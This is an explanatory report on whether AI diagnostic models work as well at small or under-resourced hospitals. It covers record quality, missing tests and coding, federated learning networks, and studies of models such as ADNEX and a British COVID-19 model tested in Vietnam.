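# AI-assisted diagnosis at under-resourced hospitals, and whether collaborative data networks widen or narrow the gap

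## Why does AI diagnosis depend on which hospital a patient can reach?

In AI-assisted diagnosis, a computer model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate how likely the patient is to have a certain disease. Doctors use the estimate when they decide whether to order another test, refer the patient elsewhere or operate. Developers build these models from past patients' records, and hospitals then apply them to new patients' records. Small, rural and poorly funded hospitals usually hold fewer records, with less information in each. Some hospitals form networks to share records or train models together. Supporters expect these networks to make up the difference, but others point out that patients who have only been to one hospital may get little from them.

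### One patient, two hospitals

A 58-year-old woman with a mass on one ovary might live near a district hospital and two hours from a teaching hospital with a cancer centre. Either hospital could run ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian mass is malignant. ADNEX needs up to nine features (pieces of information about the patient). *Clustered flexible calibration plots for binary outcomes using random effects modeling* lists them: her age, her blood level of the protein CA125, the type of hospital, and six ultrasound findings, such as the width of the mass, how much of it is solid and whether fluid has collected in the abdomen.

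At the teaching hospital, a specialist fills in all nine of the model's inputs. At the district hospital, the laboratory may not run the CA125 test, and the person doing the ultrasound may be able to measure the mass but not recognise the small growths on its inner wall, which are also an input.

The effect of missing data depends on which data are missing. *Clustered flexible calibration plots* describes the CA125 blood test as optional in the ADNEX model, and *Validation of models to diagnose ovarian cancer* reports results with and without it. When the threshold was set so that 90% of women with benign masses were not flagged, ADNEX flagged 86.5% of cancers with the blood test and 85.2% without it, a difference well inside the margin of error. A simpler score, the risk of malignancy index, flagged 70.1%. So a hospital that uses ADNEX loses very little by lacking the CA125 test. Missing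 ultrasound findings may matter much more.

Hospital type is an odd feature for a diagnostic model because it doesn't describe the patient. The same scan produces a different estimate at a cancer centre than elsewhere because cancer centres see different patients.

The hospital also matters years earlier, when the model is trained. A model learns from past patients for whom a hospital recorded both the features and the label, which is the answer to predict, here whether the mass turned out to be malignant. ADNEX was trained on 5,909 patients. A district hospital that saw 30 such women a year would need almost two centuries to collect as many, so a local model, trained only on its own records, is hardly an option. It has to use a model trained elsewhere, which reflects other hospitals' patients and machines. Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020), in *The future of digital health with federated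 learning*, warn that imbalances in patients' age and sex, or in the make of the equipment, can skew predictions and lower accuracy at particular sites.

### Measuring whether a model is any good

Suppose a model scores five patients. The two with cancer score 0.8 and 0.3, and the three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

A model's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random ill patient above a random well one. For example, two ill and three well patients make six pairs of one ill and one well patient. If the ill patient has the higher score in five of those pairs, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1.

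Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the model flags, and it depends on the score threshold doctors choose. If they act on scores above 0.4, they catch one of the two cancers, a sensitivity of 50%. If they act on scores above 0.25, they catch both. Lowering the threshold adds no false alarms in this example, but in real data it nearly always does.

Calibration is how well predicted probabilities match what happens. The five scores add up to 1.9 expected cancers, close to the actual two. Dividing every score by ten would keep the patients in the same order, so the AUC would still be 0.83, but the model would predict only 0.19 cancers, and a doctor who acts on any risk above 10% would flag nobody.

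In practice too, a model has done well on one of these measures and worse on another, though the contrast was less dramatic. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of ADNEX on 894 women recruited after the model was built. The AUC was 0.91. At the usual 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 cancers, a sensitivity of 95%, along with 164 of the 460 benign masses. (Using a 10% threshold implies accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each one that a cancer patient needs.) But the model's probabilities added up to only about 353 cancers, so there were 23% more than it predicted. A hospital can correct this by refitting the probabilities to its own outcomes, if it has recorded them. Refitting does not change the ranking of patients, so the AUC stays the same.

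Many studies instead report accuracy, the share of patients whom the model puts in the right group. ADNEX's accuracy was 79%. Accuracy is misleading when a disease is rare. If one patient in a hundred is ill, a model that flags no one is 99% accurate.

### Hospital levels

Countries classify hospitals differently, so "small" means different things in each. China grades its hospitals in three levels. According to *How to promote orderly access to medical care* (Li, Zhang and Yang, 2026), a first-level (primary) hospital has 20 to 99 beds. A second-level (secondary) hospital has 100 to 499 and typically serves a county or district. A third-level (tertiary) hospital has 500 or more, takes difficult cases from several regions and does research. *Differential effect of China's Zero Markup Drug Policy on provider-induced demand* reports that a secondary hospital needs at least 0.88 health technicians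 per bed and a tertiary hospital at least 1.03, and that every department of a tertiary hospital must have a more senior doctor.

Patients, and therefore their records, are concentrated in China's tertiary hospitals. China's National Health Commission counted 4,111 tertiary hospitals among 38,710 hospitals in its yearly statistical bulletin, *2024年我国卫生健康事业发展统计公报* (2025). These tertiary hospitals, about a tenth of the total, took 63% of all hospital admissions. In the 2018 national survey that Li and colleagues use, only 2.7% of rural residents who had recently fallen ill went to a tertiary hospital first, compared with 14.1% of urban residents. Distance to some kind of care is a much smaller problem. More than 90% of residents can reach a health facility within 15 minutes, according to the National Health Commission's *China sees wider healthcare access as system continues to grow* (2026),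 but health facilities include China's some 570,000 village clinics.

The United States has no such ladder, but it has a legal category for small, remote hospitals, the critical access hospital. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance for older people, explains the rules in its booklet *Information for Critical Access Hospitals* (2025). These hospitals have at most 25 inpatient beds, provide emergency care around the clock and keep acute patients for an average of 96 hours or less. They must be more than a 35-mile drive from any other hospital (15 miles in mountains or areas with only secondary roads), unless their state declared them necessary providers before 2006. In return, Medicare pays them slightly more than their costs for most services. The North Carolina Rural Health Research and Policy Analysis Center's *Location of Critical Access Hospitals* (2026) maps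 1,388 of them.

A Chinese secondary hospital can thus have nearly twenty times the beds of an American critical access hospital and still have fewer resources than the tertiary hospital in the next city. For diagnosis, an under-resourced hospital is one with few specialists, tests, staff or funds, whatever its grade. Another difficulty is that where the next hospital is as far away as the 35-mile rule requires, many people will have records at only one.

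### Three kinds of network

In a record exchange, doctors at one hospital can look up what another hospital has recorded about their patient, which adds features at the time of diagnosis. If the woman with the ovarian mass had a CA125 test at the teaching hospital last spring, the district doctor can use the result. The exchange doesn't help her if she has never been to the teaching hospital.

A sizeable minority of patients have records in several places. *Extent of Digital Health Fragmentation and Potential Implications for Antimicrobial Prescribing* (Schneider, Luintel and colleagues, 2026) cites national data showing that about a quarter of patients in England who came to hospital more than once in 2017/18 went to more than one hospital trust. In *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination*, which studied older Americans, 31.6%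 of readmissions were to a different hospital from the first. In that sample, patients whose two hospitals belonged to the same information exchange were more often in metropolitan areas (94.9%) than patients whose hospitals did not share one (84.7%).

Hospitals can copy their records into a pooled database, and developers then train a pooled model on all of them. Rieke and colleagues give France's Health Data Hub and Scotland's National Safe Haven as examples. They also note that removing names is often not enough to hide a patient's identity, since a face can be reconstructed from a head scan, and that a hospital that regrets sharing its records has no practical way to recall them.

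Federated learning aims to match the results of pooling patient records while leaving the records at each hospital. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients and sends out only the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or other intermediate results. A server combines them, usually by some form of averaging, and returns the combined model for another round. Rieke and colleagues report that such models can come close to models trained on pooled data and outperform those trained at a single institution. They add that a model can, under certain conditions, memorise information about the patients in its training data, so keeping records at each hospital does not guarantee privacy. Real networks are also rarer than the literature suggests, since most published studies of federated learning in healthcare are simulations at a single institution, according to *Federated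 generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026).

### Who shares what: rows and columns

Federated learning has two main forms, and the form largely determines which patients it can help. The table lists six women with ovarian masses and shows which hospital holds each feature.

| Patient | Age and width of mass | Weight over the past year | CA125 blood test | Kind of patient |
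|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | district | district | nobody | single-hospital |
| 2 | district | district | nobody | single-hospital |
| 3 | both | district | teaching | shared |
| 4 | both | district | teaching | shared |
| 5 | teaching | nobody | teaching | single-hospital |
| 6 | teaching | nobody | teaching | single-hospital |

Horizontal federated learning joins hospitals that record the same features for different patients. Here it would use the columns for age and width of mass, with patients 1 and 2 from the district hospital and 5 and 6 from the teaching hospital. *Training Together, Diagnosing Better* (2025) uses this approach to train a model to recognise a rare inherited muscle disease. Two sites in different countries hold images of different patients. Each image is one row of a table, but the sites never combine their rows in one place.

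Vertical federated learning lets hospitals train a model together when they record different features for the same patients. It uses the rows of patients 3 and 4, who appear in both hospitals' records. The district hospital has their weight, and the teaching hospital has their CA125 level. The two hospitals train a model on both features without exchanging their raw values.

Patient 1 is the difficult case. Horizontal learning gives her a model that has learned from more women than her own hospital ever saw, but it can use only what the district hospital measures. Vertical learning produces a model that needs a CA125 level, and nobody has taken hers. Huang, Wang and Han (2023), in *Vertical Federated Knowledge Transfer via Representation Distillation for Healthcare Collaboration Networks*, make this objection to ordinary vertical learning: patients get the better joint service only if they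 have been to several hospitals, which leaves out those whom region or race confines to one. (Their paper proposes a method for such patients.)

Rieke and colleagues are more hopeful. They write that patients in remote areas could receive the same high-quality AI diagnoses as patients at hospitals with many cases. Both positions can hold if the remote hospital can record every feature the model needs, as it might with a standard chest X-ray, because then it mainly lacks a better model. If it cannot, the hopeful claim needs further argument.

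### Better, or less far behind?

A network can "help" small hospitals by raising their diagnostic accuracy, or by narrowing the gap in accuracy between patients of large and under-resourced hospitals. It can do one without the other. Suppose each hospital sees 100 patients with a disease, and count how many of them the model flags before and after the hospitals join a network.

| Case | Teaching hospital | District hospital | Gap |
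|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain, gap grows | 80 → 90 | 60 → 65 | 20 → 25 |
| Both gain, gap shrinks | 80 → 84 | 60 → 75 | 20 → 9 |
| Both lose, gap shrinks | 80 → 70 | 60 → 58 | 20 → 12 |

In the top row, five more patients at the district hospital get a diagnosis they would otherwise have missed, an improvement a district doctor would surely accept. But ten more patients get one at the teaching hospital, so the relative gap widens. An ill patient at the district hospital used to be twice as likely to go unflagged as one at the teaching hospital (40 against 20), and is now three and a half times as likely (35 against 10). This outcome is plausible because an improved model has more to work with at a hospital that records more features. The bottom row shows that a smaller gap is not good in itself.

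An average over the whole network can hide a decline at one hospital. Suppose a teaching hospital has 900 ill patients and a district hospital has 100. If sensitivity rises from 80% to 90% at the teaching hospital but falls from 60% to 55% at the district hospital, it still rises from 78% to 86.5% across the network. A paper that reports only the network figure will describe a success.

AI can also improve diagnostic performance and narrow the gap at the same time. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared doctors reading images of the eardrum with and without AI support. The accuracy gap between professors and junior residents narrowed from 24.3 percentage points to 3.1, and the residents' sensitivity for the main diagnosis rose from 66.8% to 87.2%. However, the study compared doctors at one centre with one type of endoscope, so the residents had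 the same images as the professors. A district hospital often has no such image to give the model.

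## How do records at small hospitals differ from those at large ones?

Records at small hospitals usually cover fewer patients and hold fewer test results for each one. Staff may also write down or code less of what they did, and the recorded diagnosis may be wrong more often. The evidence is fairly strong for the differences in numbers of patients and test results, but weaker for coding and diagnosis, where large hospitals often do badly too.

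### Fewer patients, and fewer difficult ones

Most Chinese counties have a main county hospital, and the government assesses nearly all of these hospitals every year. The journalist Yao Changfang summarised the 2023 results, which cover 2,062 hospitals. On average, a county hospital had 535 beds, discharged 24,400 inpatients and treated 1,690 kinds of disease. That is about 14 inpatients a year for each disease.

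A few common diseases account for far more than 14 patients each. *Quality of Care in Public County Hospitals* cites yearbook figures in which pneumonia makes up 5.65% of inpatients at county hospitals, stroke 4.83% and heart failure 0.73%. An average-sized hospital would therefore see about 1,400 pneumonia patients a year, 1,200 stroke patients and 180 with heart failure. It might have enough patients to train a local model for pneumonia, but not for a rare cancer.

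Most Chinese hospitals are much smaller than this. The National Health Commission counts 22,721 (59%) with fewer than 100 beds. A 50-bed hospital with the same patient mix and as many discharges per bed as a county hospital would see about 17 people with heart failure a year.

Small hospitals also lose their difficult cases. *看病不再“跋山涉水” 家门口的医院如何“逆袭生长”?*, an article on the news site Huanqiu, describes Jinzhai, a mountain county in Anhui province where about a third of patients used to seek care elsewhere. People put up with minor illnesses at home and travelled to city or provincial hospitals for serious ones. The county's records would therefore have been especially short of serious cases, and a model trained on them would have learned mostly from easy ones.

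The Chinese government is trying to reverse this. According to Li Heng's *五部门发文支持三级医院进一步对口帮扶县级医院* (2026), five government departments want tertiary hospitals to use visiting teams, telemedicine and remote surgery to help county hospitals treat the diseases for which many patients now go elsewhere. If the plan works, difficult cases will start to build up in county records. The plan dates only from August 2026, so it can't have changed much yet.

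### Tests that nobody did

A feature can be missing because the hospital has no machine, because nobody there can operate it or read the result, or because the doctor didn't order the test.

Equipment is the easiest of these to count. In 2023 the average county hospital had 70% of the specialist equipment in the government's basic standard and 55% of that in the higher, recommended standard. For 29 items in 17 specialties, including chest surgery and blood diseases, fewer than 30% of hospitals had the item. 286 hospitals had no dialysis machine. These figures include equipment for treatment, such as dialysis machines, as well as equipment for diagnosis, so they give only a rough idea of how many features the hospitals cannot measure.

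County hospitals are also short of staff. They had an average of 211 doctors each, ranging from 308 in eastern China to 152 in the west. According to Yao's report on tertiary public hospitals, those hospitals had 3.14 million health workers across 2,168 sites, or about 1,450 per hospital, compared with 647 at the average county hospital.

Pathology matters most for diagnostic models, because pathologists confirm most cancers by examining tissue. Fewer than 80% of county hospitals had a pathology service that met the basic standard. According to a 2023 notice from the National Health Commission, a few secondary general hospitals still had no pathologist, no anaesthetist or no paediatrician. A hospital without a pathologist can record that a woman had a mass on her ovary but not whether the mass was cancer, so its records lack both a feature and the label that a diagnostic model learns to predict.

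Even where a test is available, doctors may not order it. *Quality of Care in Public County Hospitals* measures how much of the recommended care patients received at six hospitals in three counties of eastern China. The share was 55% for stroke, 50% for heart failure and 42% for pneumonia. The hospitals did worse on tests than on drugs, although these are common diseases with clear guidelines. The study included no tertiary hospitals, so it can't show whether large hospitals skip fewer tests.

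Results may also be less comparable between laboratories. In external quality assessment, an outside body checks whether laboratories get the right results. In China, 90.5% of secondary public hospitals took part in their province's scheme in 2021, and 98.2% of tertiary public hospitals took part in the national scheme in 2023. The years and schemes differ, but the gap is small, and most public hospitals at both levels have some outside check on their laboratories.

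### Records on paper and records on computer

A diagnostic model can't read a result that exists only on paper. Chinese officials grade each hospital's electronic record system from 0 to 8, so hospitals there can be compared on how they keep and share records. At grade 0, staff handle medical information by hand, according to the Commission's grading standard, *电子病历系统应用水平分级评价标准（试行）*. At grade 1, computers hold the data but do not share it over a network. *How does national power promote the improvement of the application level* (Shu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the higher grades. Data pass within a department at grade 2, between departments at grade 3 and across the whole hospital at grade 4. Hospitals share data with others in their region only from grade 7.

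| Hospitals | Year | Average grade | Share reaching a given grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary public hospitals | 2021 | 2.60 | 60% at grade 3 or higher |
| County hospitals | 2023 | 3.31 | 88% at grade 3 or higher |
| Tertiary public hospitals | 2023 | at least 3.5 | 88% at grade 4 or higher |

(The figure of 3.5 is a minimum: if 88% of hospitals have at least grade 4, the average can't be lower.)

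The table overstates the difference between secondary and tertiary hospitals because its figures are two years apart and grades were rising quickly. Shu and colleagues give a national average of 2.43 in 2020 and 3.24 in 2023. The categories probably also overlap, because the average county hospital has enough beds to count as tertiary. Still, large hospitals are clearly ahead. More than 200 secondary public hospitals were at grade 0 in 2021 and mostly kept records by hand. A 2018 order from the Commission had told all secondary hospitals to reach grade 3 by 2020, and all tertiary hospitals to reach grade 4.

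Large hospitals started investing in electronic records earlier. *Status of health information exchange* reports that most of China's tertiary hospitals put significant resources into them between 2005 and 2010, while systems in some primary hospitals were only beginning. In 2019 the government tied tertiary hospitals' grades to subsidies, insurance payments, staff pay and the careers of hospital directors.

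Large hospitals can also get help that small ones can't. At Sichuan Provincial People's Hospital, which has 4,500 beds, software and hardware companies pay 55 of the 92 people who work in the information centre. Shu and colleagues, who work at the hospital, explain that success at a large hospital is a company's best advertisement. A company would gain much less from sending engineers to a county hospital. Shu and colleagues warn that their results may overstate what smaller or rural hospitals can achieve.

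Better software does not guarantee a fuller record. Yao reports that "information islands", or systems that don't exchange data, are still common inside China's tertiary hospitals. *Assessing the quality of electronic medical records in academic hospitals* (Zabolinezhad, Eslami and colleagues, 2022) compared paper and electronic records at three Iranian hospitals that use the same software. The software had fields for every demographic item on the paper forms and 91% of the administrative and financial items, but only 43% of the items on diagnosis and treatment. It had no place for some physical examination findings or nurses' detailed notes.

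Staff also left many of the available fields empty, especially at the largest hospital. Staff at that 920-bed hospital had entered 51% of the diagnosis and treatment items that were on paper, compared with 63% at a 144-bed children's hospital and 72% at a 60-bed eye hospital. The researchers blame hospital rules that didn't require staff to enter the full medical history or course of the disease.

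### Coding: a whole system can be poor

Doctors write diagnoses in words, and hospital staff translate them into standard codes, usually from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's disease classification. Codes let a developer find every patient with a given disease without reading each file. If nobody has coded the diagnoses, someone has to extract them from the notes before the hospital can train a model.

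Nicol, Hanmer and colleagues (2021), in *Is the routine health information system ready to support the planned national*, compared coding across levels of hospital in South Africa. Fieldworkers examined 5,575 inpatient records from 44 public hospitals in ten districts, for patients admitted in March and July 2015, and found a coded diagnosis in 835 (15%). The share was 19% at tertiary hospitals, 10% at regional hospitals, which also have specialists, and 16% at district hospitals, where general practitioners and nurses provide the care. Discharge summaries, which record the final diagnosis and treatment, were slightly less common at tertiary hospitals (60% of records) than at district hospitals (66%).

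The share of records with coded diagnoses varied far more by district than by hospital level. Three of the ten districts had no coded diagnoses, while Eden, a Western Cape district with no tertiary hospital, had them in 59% of records. Eden supplied 332 of the 835 coded records, and without it the overall share would fall to 10%. A developer looking for usable records in South Africa would therefore have done better to choose by district than by hospital size.

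The hospitals' records were probably somewhat worse overall than those in the sample. Fieldwork ran from 2016 to 2019, and by then hospitals had moved or misplaced some files. When a file was missing, the team took the next one, so the sample leaves out the patients whose records were hardest to find.

Some of the differences in coding come from how hospitals are paid. Many countries pay a fixed price per patient according to the diagnosis and treatment, so a hospital can lose money when it leaves out a code. *Variations in the Quality of Care at Large Public Hospitals in Beijing* reports that the city's records are widely considered the best in China, especially since a pilot of this payment system began in 2005 and brought extra training, standard forms and electronic reporting. South Africa plans to pay regional and tertiary hospitals this way. If district hospitals have less to gain from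 coding, a gap could open between hospital levels, where the audit found little difference.

Larger hospitals may also code in more detail. In *Do coder characteristics influence validity of ICD-10 hospital discharge data?*, coders at a tertiary centre recorded more diagnoses per patient than coders elsewhere. This matters when a model uses a patient's other illnesses as features, because a small hospital's records may omit diabetes that a large hospital would have recorded.

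### When the recorded diagnosis is wrong

A wrong diagnosis harms training more than a missing one, because the model is trained to reproduce it. The same comparison of coders found that the tertiary centre's codes matched a second reading of the patients' charts no better than other hospitals' codes did. This is some evidence that large hospitals don't have more reliable labels, at least in how doctors' words are turned into codes.

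Audits of single hospitals give very different error rates. *Impact of Inaccurate Clinical Coding on Financial Outcome* reports a wrong code for the main diagnosis in 26.8% of records at a local hospital in Najran, Saudi Arabia. *Comprehensive evaluation of disease coding quality in gastroenterology* (Yuan and Quan, 2023) reports coding errors for 66 of 531 patients who had endoscopic treatment at a provincial hospital in Anhui. The main diagnosis was coded wrongly for 22 of the 531, or 4%. The whole difference can't be credited to hospital size, because the countries, diseases and reviewers also differ, and Yuan and Quan excluded patients with incomplete records.

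The causes they describe could arise at any hospital. Pathology results sometimes came back after the patient had gone home, and nobody corrected the diagnosis. Busy doctors checked records only loosely, many missed the yearly training, and coders often knew little medicine. The software gave no warning even when someone entered the wrong sex for a patient.

China's county hospitals report that diagnoses agree more than 95% of the time between admission and discharge, before and after surgery, and between doctor and pathologist. This agreement does not prove that the diagnoses are correct. A discharge diagnosis may match the admission diagnosis only because nobody looked further. The comparison with pathology is a better test, but it covers only patients whose tissue was examined and leaves out those the hospital sent elsewhere. All three comparisons omit diseases that nobody detected, and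 patients with those diseases enter the training data as healthy.

Researchers also study small hospitals the least. The Iranian audit covered only academic hospitals, and *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, an audit of records from 2023, covers a single university hospital in Malaysia. Nicol and colleagues note that most earlier studies of discharge summaries also covered only one site. The largest databases have the same bias. *The frequency of ANCA-associated vasculitis in a national database of hospitalized patients* draws on records of 43.7 million inpatients in China, all from tertiary hospitals, which must submit their discharge records daily. Much less is therefore known about record quality in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, even though most hospitals in China are that small.

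### What a blank means

When a doctor at a well-equipped hospital doesn't order a test, it is often because the patient seems unlikely to have the disease, so the missing result can be informative. At a hospital that can't run the test, a missing result gives no information about the patient.

Suppose 1,000 people with chest pain come to a teaching hospital. Doctors order a blood test for heart damage for 600 of them, of whom 120 are having a heart attack. They skip it for the other 400, whose pain seems to come from a strained muscle, and only 4 of these are having a heart attack. A model trained on these records learns that a patient without the test has a 1% risk of heart attack.

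Now 100 similar people come to a district hospital that doesn't offer the test. About 12 of them are having a heart attack, as at the teaching hospital, but everyone's result is blank. If the model relies on the blank, it will predict one heart attack. It would make this error even if the district hospital's records were accurate.

Developers can reduce this error if they know why a result is missing. For example, they can add a feature for whether the hospital offers the test. This is easy for a blood test that a hospital either has or lacks, but harder when a machine is broken for a month, the only person who can read the scan is on leave, or the patient can't afford the test. A result can also be missing because another hospital did the test.

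### Records split between hospitals

The small eye hospital in Iran often sent patients to outside laboratories and kept those results only on paper, while it entered its own laboratory's results in both the paper and electronic records. Its electronic records therefore held 21 of the 65 laboratory items that were on paper (32%), compared with about 90% at the other two hospitals. A model using the electronic records would treat most of these patients as untested.

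Referral also shortens the period that a small hospital's records cover. Huanqiu describes Hu Detian, a 64-year-old man from Jinzhai who has had kidney failure for 17 years. He used to go to a city hospital for dialysis and can now have it at his township's health centre. The results from his years in the city would be in the city hospital's records, and unless someone passes them on, the health centre won't have them.

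Record exchange only partly fills this kind of gap. Feldman and Bloomrosen (2026), in *Health Information Exchange*, review research published in 2024, including an American comparison of two exchange sources, one run by a region and one by a software vendor. Their records for the same patients often differed, and one might have the laboratory results while the other had the medicines. Doctors also need time to use the exchange, and at a hospital with few doctors, available results may go unopened. Another study in the review found that each additional hour of documentation work reduced use of the exchange by 7.1%.

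Exchanging records can also supply diagnoses missing from a hospital's data. When a district hospital refers a woman with an ovarian mass, it keeps her age and scan, and the teaching hospital learns whether she had cancer. If the pathology report comes back, the district hospital has a complete case to learn from. If it doesn't, the patients missing from the district's training data will mainly be the ones its doctors were most worried about. Few hospitals in China could exchange records this way through their record systems alone. Shu and colleagues count only five in the country at grade 7 or 8.

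## How much accuracy is lost when records are poorer?

The loss can range from almost nothing to so much that the model is barely better than guessing, depending on what is wrong with the records. A hospital may have too few cases for a model to learn from, wrong labels, or records that lack features the model needs for the current patient. Better training can make up for few cases and wrong labels, but it can't supply missing features, such as the result of a test the patient never had.

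### What better training can repair

Suppose 70% of people with a disease have a certain pattern of symptoms, and a model has to learn this figure from past patients. If a hospital has records of only ten people with the disease, five or nine of them could easily have the pattern, so the model might learn 50% or 90%. With 1,000 such patients, the figure would usually fall between 67% and 73%. The extra cases can come from other hospitals.

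Wrong labels can harm a model in different ways. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a particular pattern appears in 70 of them and in 180 of the 900 well patients, then 28% of the 250 patients with the pattern are ill. If doctors miss half of the ill patients, regardless of symptoms, and record them as healthy, a model trained on those records will estimate the risk at 14%. It will still rank patients correctly, and a developer who knows what share of cases doctors miss can correct the estimates by doubling them.

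The problem is worse if doctors test for the disease only in patients with the pattern. The 30 ill patients without it are then all recorded as healthy, and the model learns that people like them have no risk. Adding more records labelled the same way would only reinforce the mistake. Correcting it requires rechecking the diagnoses or training the model on data from a hospital that tests more widely.

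*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) gives a general account of why a model makes more errors for one group of patients than for another, splitting each group's error into variance, bias and noise. Variance is error from the chance make-up of the training records, and it falls as cases accumulate. Bias is the error of a model that is wrong on average, for example because it is too simple or because the labels were consistently wrong. Noise is the error that remains even for the best possible model that uses the available features.

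The difference in error between two groups is then the sum of the differences in these parts:

gap = |(noise₀ − noise₁) + (bias₀ − bias₁) + (variance₀ − variance₁)|

A developer can reduce a difference in noise between groups only by measuring more about each patient. Without those measurements, the developer can equalise the errors only by making the model worse than it could be for at least one group. Between a teaching hospital and a district hospital, that group would be the teaching hospital's patients.

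### The cost of a test nobody did

In the example above, a district hospital that flags everyone with the symptom pattern has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity (the share of well patients it leaves unflagged) of 80%. We assume no other combination of symptoms does better. The teaching hospital also has a laboratory test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%.

| Whom the hospital flags | Patients flagged | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed |
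|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the symptom pattern | 250 | 70 | 30 |
| Everyone with a positive laboratory test | 180 | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone with the pattern and two thirds of the rest | 750 | 90 | 10 |

The test finds 20 more ill patients while flagging 70 fewer people. Without the test, the district hospital can find 90 ill patients only by flagging three quarters of everyone who comes in (bottom row). A model trained on a million patients without the test would estimate the 70% and 80% more precisely, but it would still miss the same 30 people.

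Developers usually impute a missing feature, which means they estimate its value from the features the hospital does have. Imputation lets the model run, but the estimated value contains no new information about the patient. If a model uses symptoms and a laboratory result estimated from those symptoms, its predictions still depend on symptoms alone, so it can't be more accurate than the best model that uses only symptoms.

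A missing test result matters more for some patients than for others. *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data* (2026) proposes estimating which values the missing result could plausibly have for each patient, then checking whether they would change the model's decision. If they wouldn't, the patient can do without the test. A district hospital could use this check to decide whom to send to the teaching hospital for testing.

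Yang, Dung and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, worked with a British model that uses vital signs and blood tests to estimate whether a patient arriving at hospital has COVID-19. To use it at two hospitals in Vietnam whose database held fewer of these features, they retrained it on the features that both countries recorded. At four British hospital groups, the retrained model's AUC was 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 in earlier studies that used all the features. The training and test patients were the same, so the missing features probably caused the drop.

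Other features, such as the CA125 test in ADNEX, are easier to do without. In *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025), an AI system chose three tests for each patient, one after another, and average accuracy rose with each test. For hepatitis C, though, diagnosis was more accurate with three well-chosen results than with the full set. An ideal model can't do worse with more information, so the model with the full set must have used some of it badly. A small hospital may therefore lose little accuracy if it has the right few tests, but it can choose only from the tests it can run.

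### Language models and missing tests

General-purpose language models avoid some of these problems. A hospital can use one without training it on its own records, so having few cases or wrong labels doesn't matter. Missing information still does. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-3.3-70B diagnosed written patient cases less accurately when one kind of information at a time, such as symptoms, laboratory results or imaging, was removed.

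Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, tested ten language models available in October 2025 on patients from a large public hospital in Johannesburg. Specialists reviewed 300 of the cases to establish the correct diagnoses. All ten models scored higher on average than the ward doctors' recorded diagnoses. One of the cheaper models cost about two cents per case.

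This is encouraging for hospitals with few specialists, but the study left out patients who lacked an essential test, such as those with suspected pneumonia and no chest X-ray, or suspected stroke and no brain scan. Every patient in the study had laboratory results and at least one other type of test, such as a heart tracing or a scan. The results therefore don't show how well the models would perform at a hospital that can't provide these tests.

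The models scored about 6% higher when they received the radiologists' written reports as well as the images. A hospital that can take X-rays but has no radiologist would lose that gain.

### Patients who put off care

Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, measured how incomplete records affect patients, using data on 134,513 people in All of Us, an American research programme whose participants answer surveys and share their medical records. They grouped people by access to care rather than by hospital. In the previous year, 42.9% had trouble affording care ("cost-constrained") and 34.6% had put it off ("delayed"), with many in both groups. The rest had what the researchers call standard care.

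Zink and colleagues first looked for conditions that people reported having but that did not appear in their records. For 29 of 37 conditions, the diagnosis was missing significantly more often among people with poor access to care. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the diagnosis was missing for 47% of those with poor access and 41% of those with standard care. For depression, it was missing for 64% and 60%.

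Poor access explains only a small part of the missing diagnoses, since most people with standard care who reported depression had no record of it either. After allowing for differences between conditions, poor access lowered the chance that a reported condition was on record by 1%, or by 2% when the researchers looked only at the previous year. Some of the missing diagnoses may be in the records of hospitals outside the programme.

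The researchers then trained a model on two years of records to predict which of 52,046 people without recorded type 2 diabetes would be diagnosed with it in the next two years. The model flagged 66.4% of the new cases among people with standard care, 58.2% in the cost-constrained group and 57.0% in the delayed group. The AUC was 0.754 overall and did not differ significantly between the groups.

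The AUC can hide such a gap because it depends only on how the model ranks patients within a group. Suppose two ill people with standard care score 0.5 and 0.3, and two well people score 0.2 and 0.1. Four similar people with poor access have fewer recorded diagnoses, so the ill ones score 0.4 and 0.2 and the well ones score 0.1 and 0.05. Both ill people rank above both well people in each group, so each group has an AUC of 1. But if doctors act on scores above 0.25, they catch both ill people with standard care and only one of the two with poor access.

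Only 0.6% of the sample, about 310 people, developed diabetes. The AUC was lower in both groups with poor access, but with so few cases the study could hardly have distinguished a modest difference from chance.

The same problem makes the gap in sensitivity less certain than it looks. Zink and colleagues give margins of error below one percentage point, but the delayed group had only about 130 new cases. By the usual formula, a sensitivity of 57% in a group that size has a margin of eight or nine points either way. Age may also explain part of the gap. People with standard care averaged 58, compared with 45 in the delayed group and 50 in the cost-constrained group. A model that uses age would probably give younger people lower scores even if their records were complete.

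Missing information seems to be part of the explanation, because supplying some of it helped. Adding people's self-reported conditions raised sensitivity in the cost-constrained group from 58.2% to 69.4%, and the gaps between groups shrank greatly or disappeared. Giving the model only information about which patients had standard care helped much less. Questionnaires are a promising option for small hospitals because they are far cheaper than a laboratory.

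The gain may be somewhat inflated, though, because Zink and colleagues added all the self-reported conditions, including type 2 diabetes. Some people with "new" diabetes may have already known they had it and said so. The researchers also could not check the labels, so they counted people with undiagnosed diabetes as healthy. People who can't afford a doctor may be more likely to be undiagnosed, so the model may miss even more ill people in these groups than the figures suggest.

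### A British model in Vietnam

Moving a model from a rich hospital to a poorer one can combine all of these problems. Yang and colleagues trained their COVID-19 model on about 115,000 hospital visits in Oxford and tested it on 3,431 patients at infectious disease hospitals in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi. Even with the shorter list of features that the Vietnamese hospitals could supply, the AUC was 0.577 in Ho Chi Minh City and 0.515 in Hanoi, the latter little better than chance.

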